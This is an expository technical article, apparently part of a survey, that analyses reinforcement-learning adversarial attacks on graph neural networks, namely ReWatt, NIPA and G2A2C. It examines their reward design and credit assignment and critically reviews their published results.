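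Longer episodes make the problem worse. An agent that makes 75 changes and fails receives a single −1, which doesn't help it identify the changes at fault. Discounting also weakens the signal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 after the 75th change adds only $0.9^{74} \approx 0.0004$ to the return from the first change.

Two agents from 2019, ReWatt and NIPA, receive a reward after every change. ReWatt attacks graph classification, in which a model gives one label to a whole graph. NIPA attacks node classification by poisoning the training graph, so neither agent is an evasion attack on node classification.

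### ReWatt: moving one end of an edge

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced ReWatt in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* and published a revised version as *Graph Adversarial Attack via Rewiring* (2021). The victim model is a three-layer GCN that computes a vector for each node, takes the largest value in each position across all nodes, and classifies the graph from the result. The attacker sees only the model's predicted labels. An attack succeeds when the predicted label differs from the one the model gave the original graph, so the attacker does not need the true labels.

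The agent's only action is to rewire an edge. It picks an edge between nodes $a$ and $b$, deletes it, and links $a$ to a third node $c$ that was exactly two links away from $a$. In the five-account network, the agent could replace T's link to S1 with a link to S2, but it could not link T to G1 because no path connects T and G1.

Rewiring keeps the number of nodes, the number of edges and the total degree the same. Ma and colleagues argue that it is also harder to notice than adding or deleting edges, because it has less effect on the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, $D - A$, where $D$ holds the node degrees. These eigenvalues describe how well connected the graph is. To a first approximation, a rewiring changes the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, with eigenvector $x_i$, by

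$$\Delta\lambda_i = (x_i[a] - x_i[c])^2 - (x_i[a] - x_i[b])^2$$

The first term comes from the new edge and the second from the deleted edge, so the two partly cancel. For the smallest eigenvalues, both terms also tend to be small, because nearby nodes have similar entries in the eigenvector.

Ma and colleagues tested the claim on the Reddit graphs that ReWatt had attacked successfully. The original graphs had an average of 2.6 connected components. Rewiring raised this to 3.02, while the same number of edge additions and deletions raised it to 5.2. But the 5.2 figure is weak evidence about RL-S2V, which Ma and colleagues observe mostly adds edges. Adding an edge can never split a graph, so the comparison must have included many deletions, which easily break up graphs as sparse as these.

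The agent first chooses an edge, then which end of that edge stays in place, then the new node to connect to that end. A separate network gives the probabilities at each stage, and training adjusts them directly, as it does for the actor in an actor-critic method. Starting from an existing edge narrows the search considerably, because an average graph in the largest dataset has about 76,000 pairs of nodes but only 457 edges. This sparsity also explains RL-S2V's tendency to add edges, since a pair picked at random from such a graph is unconnected more than 99% of the time.

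### A penalty for each further step

A fixed number of changes would be a large alteration to a small graph and a minor one to a large graph. ReWatt therefore has a flexible budget of $K = p\,|E|$ rewirings, where $|E|$ is the number of edges and $p$ is a small percentage. After each rewiring, the attacker queries the model and the agent receives

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the label has changed} \\ -1/K & \text{if it has not} \end{cases}$$

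The episode ends as soon as the label changes or the budget runs out. Without discounting, an agent that succeeds at step $m$ gets a return of $1 - (m-1)/K$, and one that fails gets −1. With a budget of ten, the return falls from 1 for success at the first step to 0.1 for success at the tenth. This reward therefore favors using as few rewirings as possible, unlike RL-S2V's.

The step penalty solves only part of the credit-assignment problem. The agent learns which rewiring changed the label, and because the episode stops there, no later rewiring can undo the success or share the credit. But every earlier rewiring earns the same $-1/K$, whether it moved the graph closer to the decision boundary or further away. The agent sees only labels, so it cannot tell these cases apart from a single query and has to learn the value of preparatory changes from the outcomes of many episodes.

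The more frequent reward also requires more queries. ReWatt needs one query per rewiring, or up to $K$ per training episode, whereas RL-S2V needs only one per episode. An attacker who wants to stop at the first success also has to make queries during the attack.

### Results on Reddit and IMDB graphs

Ma and colleagues used three collections of social graphs. Reddit-12K has 11,929 graphs in 12 classes, and Reddit-5K has 4,999 somewhat larger graphs in five classes. IMDB has 1,500 small, dense graphs in three classes, with an average of 13 nodes and 66 edges. In each collection, the victim model, the agent and the final test used separate graphs, so the test measures whether the policy works on graphs the agent has not seen.

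To compare ReWatt with RL-S2V, they fixed the budget at one, two or three rewirings and allowed RL-S2V twice as many edge changes, since each rewiring deletes one edge and adds another. The success rate is the share of test graphs whose label changed:

| Success rate of ReWatt / RL-S2V | Reddit-12K | Reddit-5K | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewiring | 14.4 / 9.5% | 9.0 / 4.5% | 22.3 / 2.0% |
| Two rewirings | 21.6 / 18.5% | 16.9 / 16.9% | 22.3 / 6.0% |
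| Three rewirings | 23.4 / 21.1% | 18.0 / 18.0% | 22.6 / 3.3% |

ReWatt has a clear lead only on IMDB. On Reddit-5K the two agents tie at the two larger budgets, and the gap at the smallest budget is four or five graphs in a test set of about 100 (2% of the collection). On Reddit-12K the lead shrinks from 4.9 percentage points to 2.3 as the budget grows, though it should have grown if rewards at every step mainly helped with longer sequences.

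ReWatt's success rate on IMDB barely rises with the budget, possibly because many of these graphs are close to complete. In a complete graph, every pair of nodes shares an edge, so no node is two links away from another and the agent has no valid move.

A second experiment used the flexible budget and included two variants of the agent. ReWatt-a may attach the edge to any node in the graph, and ReWatt-n has a fixed penalty of −0.5 per step instead of $-1/K$. There were also two random baselines, one that could use the whole budget and one that made only as many rewirings as ReWatt had needed on the same graph.

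| Graphs and budget (share of edges) | ReWatt | ReWatt-a (no two-hop limit) | ReWatt-n (fixed penalty) | Random, full budget | Random, as many steps as ReWatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-12K, 1% | 24.8% | 26.1% | 17.6% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Reddit-12K, 2% | 33.3% | 35.1% | 25.7% | 15.7% | 6.7% |
| Reddit-12K, 3% | 36.5% | 42.8% | 31.1% | 21.6% | 9.5% |
| Reddit-5K, 1% | 11.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
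| Reddit-5K, 2% | 20.2% | 21.3% | 14.6% | 12.4% | 6.7% |
| Reddit-5K, 3% | 27.0% | 30.3% | 19.1% | 16.9% | 11.0% |
| IMDB, 1% | 22.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| IMDB, 2% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 21.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| IMDB, 3% | 22.6% | 23.6% | 21.6% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The agent has learned something useful about where to rewire. On IMDB, random rewiring almost never works, and on Reddit-12K ReWatt succeeds about four times as often as random rewiring with the same number of steps. But when random rewiring may use its full budget of 3%, it reaches more than half of ReWatt's success rate on both Reddit collections. The two-hop limit makes ReWatt's changes less conspicuous but lowers its success rate by up to 6.3 percentage points.

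Scaling the penalty to the budget appears to help, since ReWatt beats ReWatt-n in every row. With a fixed penalty of −0.5, a failed attack earns −2 on a graph with a budget of 4 and −7 on one with a budget of 14, so large graphs may dominate training. But both agents receive a penalty at every step, and Ma and colleagues did not test ReWatt without a penalty or with a reward only at the end. ReWatt also differs from RL-S2V in its actions, its learning algorithm and its ability to stop early, so we cannot tell from the experiments how much of its advantage comes from the reward.

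Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. Ma and colleagues reported a 38.7% success rate for ReWatt on Reddit-12K with the 3% budget in their 2019 preprint, but 36.5% in the published version. The figures for all the other methods on that dataset stayed the same. This 2.2-point change is about as large as ReWatt's lead over RL-S2V with three rewirings.

In the two attacked graphs that Ma and colleagues show in detail, every rewiring involves the node with the most edges. A simple rule, such as moving edges to or from that node, might therefore achieve some of the same effect without training, but they did not include it among their baselines.

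### NIPA: fake nodes with chosen labels

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed NIPA, short for node injection poisoning attack. A conference version, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Node Injections*, followed in 2020. The attacker injects fake nodes before the owner trains a GCN, for instance by sending friend requests from new accounts to real users. NIPA tries to make the trained model mislabel as many of the real, unlabelled nodes as possible, rather than one particular target node.

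The attacker fixes the number of fake nodes in advance as a share $r$ of the real ones, and the number of new edges is $r\,|V|$ times the average degree. The experiments use a version of Citeseer with 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges, so $r = 1\%$ means 21 fake nodes and about 75 new edges. On Pubmed, $r = 10\%$ means nearly 2,000 fake nodes and almost 8,900 new edges. The episode ends when the agent has added all the new edges.

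The state consists of the graph as modified so far and the current labels of the fake nodes. The agent represents the graph by averaging structure2vec embeddings over all nodes, and a small neural network encodes the labels. Each action then has three parts:

1. Choose a fake node.
2. Choose any other node, real or fake, and link the two.
3. Choose a class label for the fake node from the first part.

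NIPA extends RL-S2V's two-step choice to three steps, in which the agent picks a fake node, a partner to connect it to, and a label for the fake node. On Citeseer with 21 fake nodes, there are $21 \times 2{,}131 \times 6$, or about 268,500, combinations. Choosing one part at a time leaves 21 + 2,131 + 6 = 2,158 options to score. NIPA uses a separate Q-network for each step. A fake node ends up with several edges on average, and the agent can change the node's label each time it picks that node in the first step.

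The third part gives the attacker an unusual amount of power. In the five-account network, it would be like opening an account, using it to befriend spammers and having the moderator record it as genuine. Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues (2023) point out in *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* that an attacker does not control the labelling. Their attack is designed to make fake nodes resemble a harmless class, so that the person labelling them will assign them to it.

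### A reward based on many nodes

Sun and colleagues avoid a single reward of ±1 at the end because the episodes are long and the agent needs feedback along the way. They also argue that success is a matter of degree, since the attack aims to lower accuracy across the graph. They therefore measure the error after each action, which is the number of mislabelled nodes in a chosen set divided by the size of the graph. The agent receives +1 if the action raised the error and −1 otherwise.

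NIPA's reward is +1 if an action increases the number of mislabelled nodes and −1 otherwise. Ignoring the size of the change is meant to make training more stable, since accuracy may hardly differ between one step and the next. But the total reward can then misrepresent the damage. If four actions change the number of mislabelled nodes by +1, +1, +1 and −3, the rewards add up to 2, although the attack has achieved nothing. If the changes are 0, 0, 0 and +10, the rewards add up to −2, although ten more nodes are mislabelled. An agent that maximises this return therefore does not necessarily maximise the damage. A reward equal to the change in the number of errors would avoid this problem, because the rewards would add up to the total damage.

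Sun and colleagues also measure the error on different nodes in the two versions of the paper. The preprint uses a validation set, which the model does not train on, and the conference version uses the training set. A GCN often fits its training labels closely, so its error on those nodes may stay low while it does worse on other nodes. The validation set would probably give a more useful signal.

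### Which model supplies the reward

NIPA cannot get its reward from the victim model, because the owner has not trained that model yet. The attacker instead trains a separate model to supply the reward, which Sun and colleagues call a simulated classifier. NIPA therefore makes no queries to the victim model, but the attacker needs the graph, the features and the training labels, which places NIPA closer to a gray-box attack than a black-box one. The experiments use a GCN for both models, so they do not test whether the fake nodes would harm a different type of network.

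The simulated classifier's error measures poisoning only if the classifier is trained on the modified graph. Its parameters are defined as those that minimise the training loss on the graph after the latest change, so strictly the attacker has to retrain it at every step. In their algorithm, Sun and colleagues compute the reward at each step but give no training schedule. DeepRobust's implementation follows the definition by retraining the classifier after each completed three-part action, then measures accuracy on the validation nodes and assigns a reward of +1 or −1.

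This code shows how other researchers understood the method, but it is not reliable evidence of NIPA's performance. A copy of its example script, *test nipa* on Hugging Face, prints a warning that the developers have not reproduced the published performance. In *Issues related to graph injection attacks on NIPA*, a discussion on the project's code repository, a user reports problems with the NIPA code, and someone agrees in a reply that it contains a bug.

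Each reward takes a lot of computation because the model must be retrained. If training a GCN takes 200 passes through the network, each followed by a weight update, an episode with 75 edges takes 15,000 such passes, and 1,000 episodes take 15 million. An attacker who could query a fixed model would need 75 queries per episode, each requiring one pass and no updates.

If the attacker had to use the real model instead of a stand-in, waiting for the owner to retrain it would be a bigger problem than the computation. Sharma and colleagues argue that poisoning is realistic because owners of social and transaction networks often retrain their models as new data arrive. But even if the owner retrained every night, a 75-edge episode would take two and a half months, at one retraining per edge. The attacker would also have to remove the fake nodes before starting the next episode, and real users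 would keep changing the network in the meantime.

The feedback is also noisier because training usually starts from random weights, so two models trained on the same graph can classify a few nodes differently. NIPA's reward depends on whether the error increases at all, so one extra chance mistake turns it from −1 to +1. A fixed model without random components gives the same output for the same graph, so any change in its error comes from the change to the graph.

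### Accuracy after poisoning

Sun and colleagues tested NIPA on Citeseer, Pubmed and Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 nodes. They compared it with random edges, with preferential attachment, which favours well-connected nodes, and with FGA, which chooses edges by their gradients. In a further variant of NIPA, the fake nodes have random labels. The table gives the GCN's accuracy with 1% and 10% fake nodes, averaged over five random splits of the data:

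| Accuracy with 1% / 10% fake nodes | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Random edges | 75.8 / 71.5% | 84.0 / 75.6% | 84.9 / 77.0% |
| Preferential attachment | 75.8 / 68.1% | 82.7 / 77.4% | 84.9 / 76.2% |
| FGA | 71.3 / 66.9% | 82.1 / 76.2% | 84.2 / 75.5% |
| NIPA, random labels | 71.9 / 63.0% | 80.4 / 72.1% | 84.1 / 70.4% |
| NIPA | 70.1 / 62.0% | 79.0 / 69.8% | 82.4 / 69.0% |

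NIPA lowers accuracy the most in every column. With 10% fake nodes, it lowers accuracy by 15 to 17 percentage points, about five to seven more than FGA does. With 1%, its lead over FGA on Citeseer is only 1.2 points, no larger than the standard deviation of either result. Choosing the fake nodes' labels adds between 1 and 2.3 points, so most of NIPA's effect does not depend on it.

Random edges also do considerable harm. With 10% fake nodes, they account for 38% of NIPA's drop in accuracy on Citeseer, 52% on Pubmed and 63% on Cora-ML. The fake nodes' features, which NIPA does not learn, may be responsible. Sun and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the average features of the real nodes, and describe the result as similar to real features. On Citeseer, though, each of the 3,703 word features is 0 or 1. A document with 36 of these words has a feature vector of length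 6, while the noise alone has a typical length of about 61. Without further rescaling, the fake nodes would be easy to spot and would strongly influence their neighbours.

*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) supports this explanation. The paper reimplements NIPA, because the original code was not public, and matches the published poisoning results only when the features are left as continuous numbers. It suggests that these features account for the published performance.

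### Using the whole-graph reward for evasion

An evasion attacker could use a reward like NIPA's against a model that is already trained. The attacker would add an edge, submit the graph, and count the nodes whose predicted labels now differ from their true classes or from the model's original predictions. Each step would take one query and no retraining. The third part of NIPA's action, choosing a fake node's label, would have no effect because a GCN uses labels only in training.

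The damage would also become local, because in a two-layer GCN with fixed weights, a new edge can affect only nodes within about two links of it. This makes it easier for the agent to connect a reward with its cause. Under poisoning, the same edge can shift the weights and alter predictions anywhere in the graph, so an evasion attacker would probably need to spread the fake nodes more widely to do as much harm.

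Counting errors over many nodes partly makes up for the lack of scores. A single target may be far from the decision boundary, but among a thousand nodes some are likely to be near it, and even a modest change may push one of them across. This reward helps an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy. It is less suitable for an attacker with a single target, since a change that makes the model mislabel T but corrects its labels for two other accounts would earn −1.

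The one reported adaptation of NIPA to evasion had little success. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* limits each attack to one fake node with a single edge, and the node's features must be of the same kind as those in the original graph. Against a GCN, NIPA raised the misclassification rate from 8.15% to 10.54% on a Reddit graph, from 21.01% to 22.20% on a graph of products bought together, and from 22.04% to 22.99% on Citeseer. The paper's proposed method, G-NIA, reached 99.90% on the Reddit graph under the same limits. G-NIA trains a network to generate both the features and the edge, using gradients from a surrogate model.

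NIPA could add only one edge in this comparison, so it had no sequence of changes to learn from, and the comparison does not test the benefit of rewards at every step. The results suggest that an evasion agent limited to realistic features has to choose those features well, which NIPA was not designed to do.

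## G2A2C: adding a node and rewarding the change in loss

G2A2C, short for Gradient-free Graph Advantage Actor Critic, is an evasion agent that chooses both the features and the edges of the nodes it injects. It attacks one target at a time. After each new edge, its reward is the change in the victim model's loss on that target. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan et al., 2022) introduced a first version called GA2C, and *Let Graph be the Go Board* (Ju, Fan et al., 2023) introduced G2A2C.

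### Why add an account

Ju and colleagues justify node injection with the example of a spammer, who can't add or remove friendships between other people but can open new accounts and send friend requests. In *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, another version of the NIPA paper, Sun and colleagues likewise argue that faking profiles takes less effort than changing links between existing nodes. On a citation network, an attacker could publish a paper that cites the target without changing anyone else's references.

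In the five-account network, T's owner can make the model label T genuine without anyone else's cooperation, by opening an account with a feature of −1 and accepting its friend request. Befriending G1 would also have worked, but only if G1 had agreed. The advantage of adding an account shrinks when an agent links it to people other than the target, because they would have to agree too. G2A2C can choose any node in the graph as a neighbour, and its experiments assume that every link succeeds.

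### The argument against surrogate models

Several earlier injection attacks train a surrogate model and follow its gradients. *Let Graph Be the Go Board* argues that these attacks become much less effective when the surrogate's architecture differs from the victim's. A new node that changes a GCN's prediction may fail against a model that weights neighbours differently. G2A2C queries the victim model directly, so its feedback always reflects the victim's decision boundary, and the attacker doesn't need training labels to build a surrogate. However, it requires many queries, which a surrogate attack avoids.

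"Gradient-free" refers only to the victim model. The agent's own networks still learn by gradient descent.

The evidence is mixed on how much an attack weakens when it relies on a surrogate. In the preprint, Ju and colleagues ran two gradient-based attacks, G-NIA and AFGSM, with a surrogate and found that both did much worse than in their original papers. They did not compare a surrogate that matched the victim with one that did not, so other differences in the setup may explain part of the drop in performance. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), which introduced the early gradient-based attack Nettack, had reported that its attacks also worked on other node classification models.

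In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three gradient-based injection attacks a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim, the most favourable case for surrogates. When the attacker could inject nodes equal to 5% of the graph, all three lowered accuracy more than G2A2C did on each of six graphs. However, one budget covered the whole test set, a task G2A2C was not designed for. Avoiding a surrogate should help most when the attacker can't guess the victim's architecture and can make many queries.

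### One episode, step by step

The attacker sets three budgets: the number of new nodes per target, the number of edges per new node, and the number of active features per new node. An episode then runs as follows:

1. Query the victim model on the original graph and record the label it predicts for the target.
2. Read the target's neighbourhood and generate features for a new node.
3. Choose an existing node and link the new node to it.
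4. Submit the modified graph and calculate the reward from the model's output.
5. Stop if the target's label has changed. Otherwise add another edge, or another node once the current one has all its edges, until the budget runs out.

In step 2, a small GNN with two layers reads the part of the graph within two links of the target. It combines a summary of this neighbourhood with the target's own embedding, and gives each possible feature $j$ a value $z_j$. The agent then mixes this value with the feature's average $\bar x_j$ in the neighbourhood:

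$$p_j = \alpha z_j + (1-\alpha)\,\bar x_j$$

In the preprint, $\alpha$ is 0.5, so if the network gives a word a value of 0.9 and one in ten nearby documents contains it, $p_j$ is 0.5. Averaging makes the new node's words more like those of nearby documents, which should make it less conspicuous.

The agent adds random noise to $\ln p_j$ and rounds the result to 0 or 1. With the preprint's formula, a feature appears only about 63% of the time even when $p_j = 1$, so the agent keeps trying other combinations. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training computes gradients as if the value had not been rounded, a technique called a straight-through estimator.

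A penalty keeps the number of active features close to the budget $\beta_f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \Big(\sum_j x_j - \beta_f\Big)^2$$

With a budget of 20, a node with 30 active features and a node with 10 both incur a penalty of 100. The penalty therefore favours using the budget exactly, whereas the formal problem statement only sets an upper limit.

Ju and colleagues chose an actor-critic method because of this step. A Q-learning agent that selected 20 of 1,000 features in a single action would have to compare more than $10^{41}$ combinations. This argument applies only if the agent selects all the features at once. An agent that added one feature at a time, much as RL-S2V chooses an edge one endpoint at a time, would have to score only 19,810 candidates in total, although its episodes would be longer.

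For step 3, a second GNN takes the entire graph and the new node's features as input and scores every node as a possible neighbour. The agent adds 1 to the scores of the target's existing neighbours, which multiplies their odds by about 2.7. Early in training, this modestly reduces the choice of edges too far from the target to affect the victim model's prediction. On Cora, if all scores were equal, the new node would have a 0.15% chance of being linked to one of the neighbours of a target that has four, and the adjustment raises this to 0.40%. In the preprint, an agent without the adjustment eventually did about as well but took noticeably longer to train.

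The preprint's algorithm stores the agent's edge choices and their rewards in memory, but not its feature choices. The training signal can still reach the feature network through the edge network, which takes the new features as input. But the algorithm does not show how the agent directly credits a good set of features, even though the features matter a great deal to the attack.

### The reward and the information it requires

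Let $\hat y$ be the label that the victim model gave the target on the original graph, and let $p_{\hat y}(G_t)$ be the probability it gives that label on the graph after $t$ edges. The loss and the reward for the next edge are

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\ln p_{\hat y}(G_t) \qquad\qquad r_{t+1} = \mathcal{L}_{t+1} - \mathcal{L}_t$$

The agent receives a positive reward for adding an edge that makes the model less confident in its original answer, and a negative reward for one that makes it more confident. If the label has changed by the end of the episode, the agent also receives a bonus, given in the preprint as an indicator with the value 1. It receives no reward for generating a node, because an isolated node does not affect the target.

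The preprint gives the loss difference as the reward only for steps before the last one, but it calls the bonus "extra", which suggests that the last step earns both. The calculations below assume so. If the last step earned only the bonus, an agent with a budget of one edge would never receive a reward based on the loss.

G2A2C uses the model's initial prediction, which the attacker gets from one query, as its reference throughout. Its reward therefore does not require the target's true class, unlike RL-S2V's.

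But G2A2C needs score feedback. With labels alone, the attacker couldn't calculate $p_{\hat y}$, and only the bonus would remain in the reward. The attacker would also have to redesign the critic's input, which combines the critic's own embedding of the target with the class probabilities that the victim model returns for the current graph.

Ju and colleagues tested how much the loss-based reward contributes by training a variant of GA2C with a reward based on accuracy, which gives no credit to an edge unless it changes the label. With three injected nodes per target, the victim GCN's accuracy was:

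| Accuracy after the attack | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.3% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| Reward based on accuracy | 56.4% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| Reward based on loss | 51.8% | 57.1% | 52.8% |

On Cora, the variant achieved only 42% of the full agent's drop in accuracy, compared with about three-quarters on the other two graphs. Comparing the variant with the full agent gives better evidence for frequent rewards than the ReWatt experiments do, because the rest of the agent stayed the same. The comparison still combines two effects, since the loss-based reward arrives more often and contains more information than a label. The variant's critic presumably still received scores, so an attacker with label-only feedback might do even worse.

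### Why the rewards add up to the total change in loss

Over an episode of $T$ edges, every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With no discounting, they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\mathcal{L}_{t+1} - \mathcal{L}_t) = \mathcal{L}_T - \mathcal{L}_0$$

The return is the final loss minus the initial loss, plus 1 if the label has changed, so an agent can't collect extra reward by lowering the loss and raising it again. NIPA's rewards of ±1 lack this property.

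For example, suppose the attacker of T injects an account with a feature of −1 and may give it two edges. The agent first links it to S1 and then to T:

| Graph | Spam probability of T | Loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account has no links | 0.626 | 0.468 | – |
| Linked to S1 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 0.042 |
| Linked to S1 and T | 0.428 | 0.848 | 0.338, plus a bonus of 1 |

The two loss-based rewards add up to 0.380, which is 0.848 minus 0.468, and the bonus brings the return to 1.380. The first edge doesn't change the label, but the agent gets a small positive reward for adding it and so learns that the edge helped.

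If the agent links the new account to T first, the loss rises to 0.883, the label changes and the episode ends with a return of 1.415. This attack uses one fewer edge and earns a higher return, because a link to S1 would only have diluted the new account's influence on T. If the episode had continued with that link, the second reward would have been −0.035 and the loss-based rewards would again have totalled 0.380.

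In their experiments, Ju and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, and the cancellation is then no longer exact. For two edges, the discounted sum of the loss-based rewards is

$$(\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_0) + \gamma(\mathcal{L}_2 - \mathcal{L}_1) = \gamma \mathcal{L}_2 + (1-\gamma)\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_0$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the intermediate loss has a weight of 0.05, so the agent slightly prefers edges that raise the loss early. The return in the table falls from 1.380 to 1.313, while the direct attack on T still earns 1.415. A bonus after twelve edges adds only 0.57 to the return from the first edge. An agent with a single edge has no later reward to discount, so $\gamma$ does not affect its return.

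### When a higher loss does not change the label

An attacker wants wrong labels, but a higher loss does not always produce them. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) demonstrated this with an attack that uses neither reinforcement learning nor queries. The attacker adds the same small change to the features of 1% of the nodes and chooses only which nodes to alter. One strategy, RWCS, picks the nodes with the most influence on the rest of the graph, as measured by random walks.

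On Citeseer, RWCS raised a GCN's loss almost linearly as the feature changes grew, but the fall in accuracy soon levelled off. Influential nodes often affect the same neighbours, and once the model mislabels a node, further changes can raise the loss on that node but cannot lower accuracy further. Ma, Ding and Mei therefore designed a second strategy, GC-RWCS, which spreads out the altered nodes and ignores nodes that earlier choices have probably already affected. Of the strategies compared, GC-RWCS raised the loss least but lowered accuracy most when the feature changes were larger. In their main test on Citeseer, RWCS reduced the GCN's accuracy from 75.1% to 69.9%, and GC-RWCS reduced it to 65.1%.

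Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, found the same problem in attacks that add and remove edges with a budget shared by all nodes. On large graphs, the cross-entropy often rose while accuracy stayed the same, because the attack used its budget on nodes that the model already misclassified. An attack can raise the loss more by targeting these nodes than by causing new errors. For example, reducing a misclassified node's true-class probability from 0.30 to 0.01 raises its loss by 3.40 without adding an error, while reducing a correctly classified node's from 0.55 to 0.45 in a two-class problem adds an error but raises its loss by only 0.20.

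G2A2C mostly avoids this problem because it attacks one target at a time and stops when the label changes. Geisler and colleagues note that maximising cross-entropy is often enough for a single node. With two classes, it is exactly the right goal, since the label changes when the loss passes $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

With more than two classes, the edge that raises the loss most may not change the label, even for a single target. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. One edge would change them to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and another to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20. The first edge produces the higher loss, 1.02 against 0.97, but only the second changes the label. With $C$ classes, the model can keep predicting the original label until the loss reaches $\ln C$, which is 1.95 for Cora's seven classes.

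The bonus corrects the ranking in this example, giving the second edge a reward of 1.05 and the first 0.11. For an attack with one edge and at most five classes, a bonus of 1 always ranks an edge that changes the label above one that doesn't. With six or more classes, exceptions are possible, but only if the model spreads its probabilities almost evenly. The attacker could also reward the agent for reducing the margin between the original class and the highest-scoring other class, since this margin crosses zero exactly when the label changes. Liu and colleagues use a loss of this kind in their attack.

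Another gap comes from measuring the loss against the predicted label. If the model mislabels a node before the attack, changing the predicted label may correct the mistake, and always does when there are only two classes. The attacker counts this as a success, even though it lowers the misclassification rate.

### Results with one node and one edge

In the main experiment, Ju and colleagues allowed one injected node with a single edge per target. They used eight datasets: the three citation networks, two graphs of Amazon products, a graph of Wikipedia articles, a larger product graph and a Reddit graph. Averaged over ten runs, the misclassification rate rose from 18.4% to 36.3% on Cora and from 8.5% to 98.7% on Reddit.

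On Cora, this is a net 22% of the nodes the model had classified correctly. Dai and colleagues searched exhaustively for the best edge to delete and overturned about 13%, though against a different trained GCN. One well-designed new neighbour can therefore do more harm than deleting any existing edge, probably because the attacker also controls the neighbour's features.

On Reddit, almost every target is vulnerable, perhaps partly because the graph has continuous features. These give an attacker finer control than Cora's features, which are all 0 or 1. In Liu and colleagues' tests, G2A2C also did more damage on versions of Cora and Citeseer with continuous features, although those versions may differ from the originals in other ways.

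The Reddit result is weaker evidence against surrogates than it first appears, because G-NIA had already reached 99.90% with a surrogate on a Reddit graph under the same limits. Ju and colleagues took their Reddit data from G-NIA's developers, so the two figures should be roughly comparable.

The preprint gives a closer comparison with the strongest baselines on the citation networks. Here each injected node may have as many edges as an average node in the graph, or about four on Cora. Node + Nettack combines features generated by GA2C with edges chosen by Nettack. The table shows the GCN's accuracy with one and three injected nodes per target:

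| Accuracy with 1 / 3 injected nodes | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.3% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| Random features and edges | 70.2 / 69.1% | 81.1 / 80.2% | 79.0 / 77.2% |
| NIPA | 69.1 / 65.9% | 80.9 / 77.8% | 77.4 / 74.0% |
| Node + Nettack | 65.3 / 55.2% | 75.5 / 69.6% | 71.2 / 59.9% |
| G-NIA | 65.7 / 55.3% | 75.2 / 69.3% | 70.2 / 57.2% |
| AFGSM | 65.2 / 54.8% | 74.6 / 66.3% | 71.5 / 59.3% |
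| GA2C | 62.6 / 51.8% | 70.8 / 57.1% | 61.3 / 52.8% |

GA2C beat the best baseline by 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points. Ju and colleagues averaged ten runs but gave no measure of variation. With one injected node, GA2C lowered accuracy on Cora by 10.7 points, while the later G2A2C, with only one edge, raised misclassification by 17.9 points. An agent allowed more edges could have done at least as well by stopping after one, so the preprint's GA2C agent was some way from the best possible attack.

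Two further baselines test GA2C's features and edges separately. On Cora with three nodes, accuracy was 75.8% with GA2C's features and random edges to the target or its neighbours, and 76.3% with random features and GA2C's edges. Compared with a fully random attack, each part alone lowers accuracy by about four points, but together they lower it by 23. The other two graphs show the same pattern, so most of the attack's effect depends on using GA2C's features and edges together.

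The fully random baseline is weak because it can link the new node to any part of the graph. Lan and Yuan (2026) reran G2A2C with one node and one edge in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*. In the same test, their random injection raised a GCN's misclassification rate on Pubmed from 23.7% to 62.8%, while G2A2C raised it to 81.2%. Much of an attack's apparent success on Pubmed may therefore require no learning.

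### Other victim models and larger budgets

The published code can attack three types of GNN besides the GCN. SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear steps between layers, GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and APPNP spreads predictions over longer distances while preserving some of each node's own prediction. In Lan and Yuan's rerun on Cora, G2A2C added 17 percentage points to SGC's misclassification rate and 13 to the GCN's, but only 6 to GAT's and 3 to APPNP's. Querying the victim directly avoids the mismatch between a surrogate and the victim, but some models are still harder to attack than others.

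The number of injected nodes has the largest effect in the preprint's budget analysis. Each additional node lowers accuracy. On Cora, the first node lowers it by 10.7 points, the second by 4.6 and the third by 9.1. On Pubmed, the first lowers it by 17.7 points and the third by only 0.5. More edges per node also help the attacker, and accuracy falls below 50% with twice the standard number of edges on Citeseer and two and a half times on Cora. Allowing more features per node has the smallest effect, with no further gain beyond one and a half times the standard budget.

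These budgets are large for a single target. Three new nodes with four edges each can add as many as twelve links near a Cora document, when the average document has four neighbours. The published code defaults to one node with one edge, which is a stricter and more informative test.

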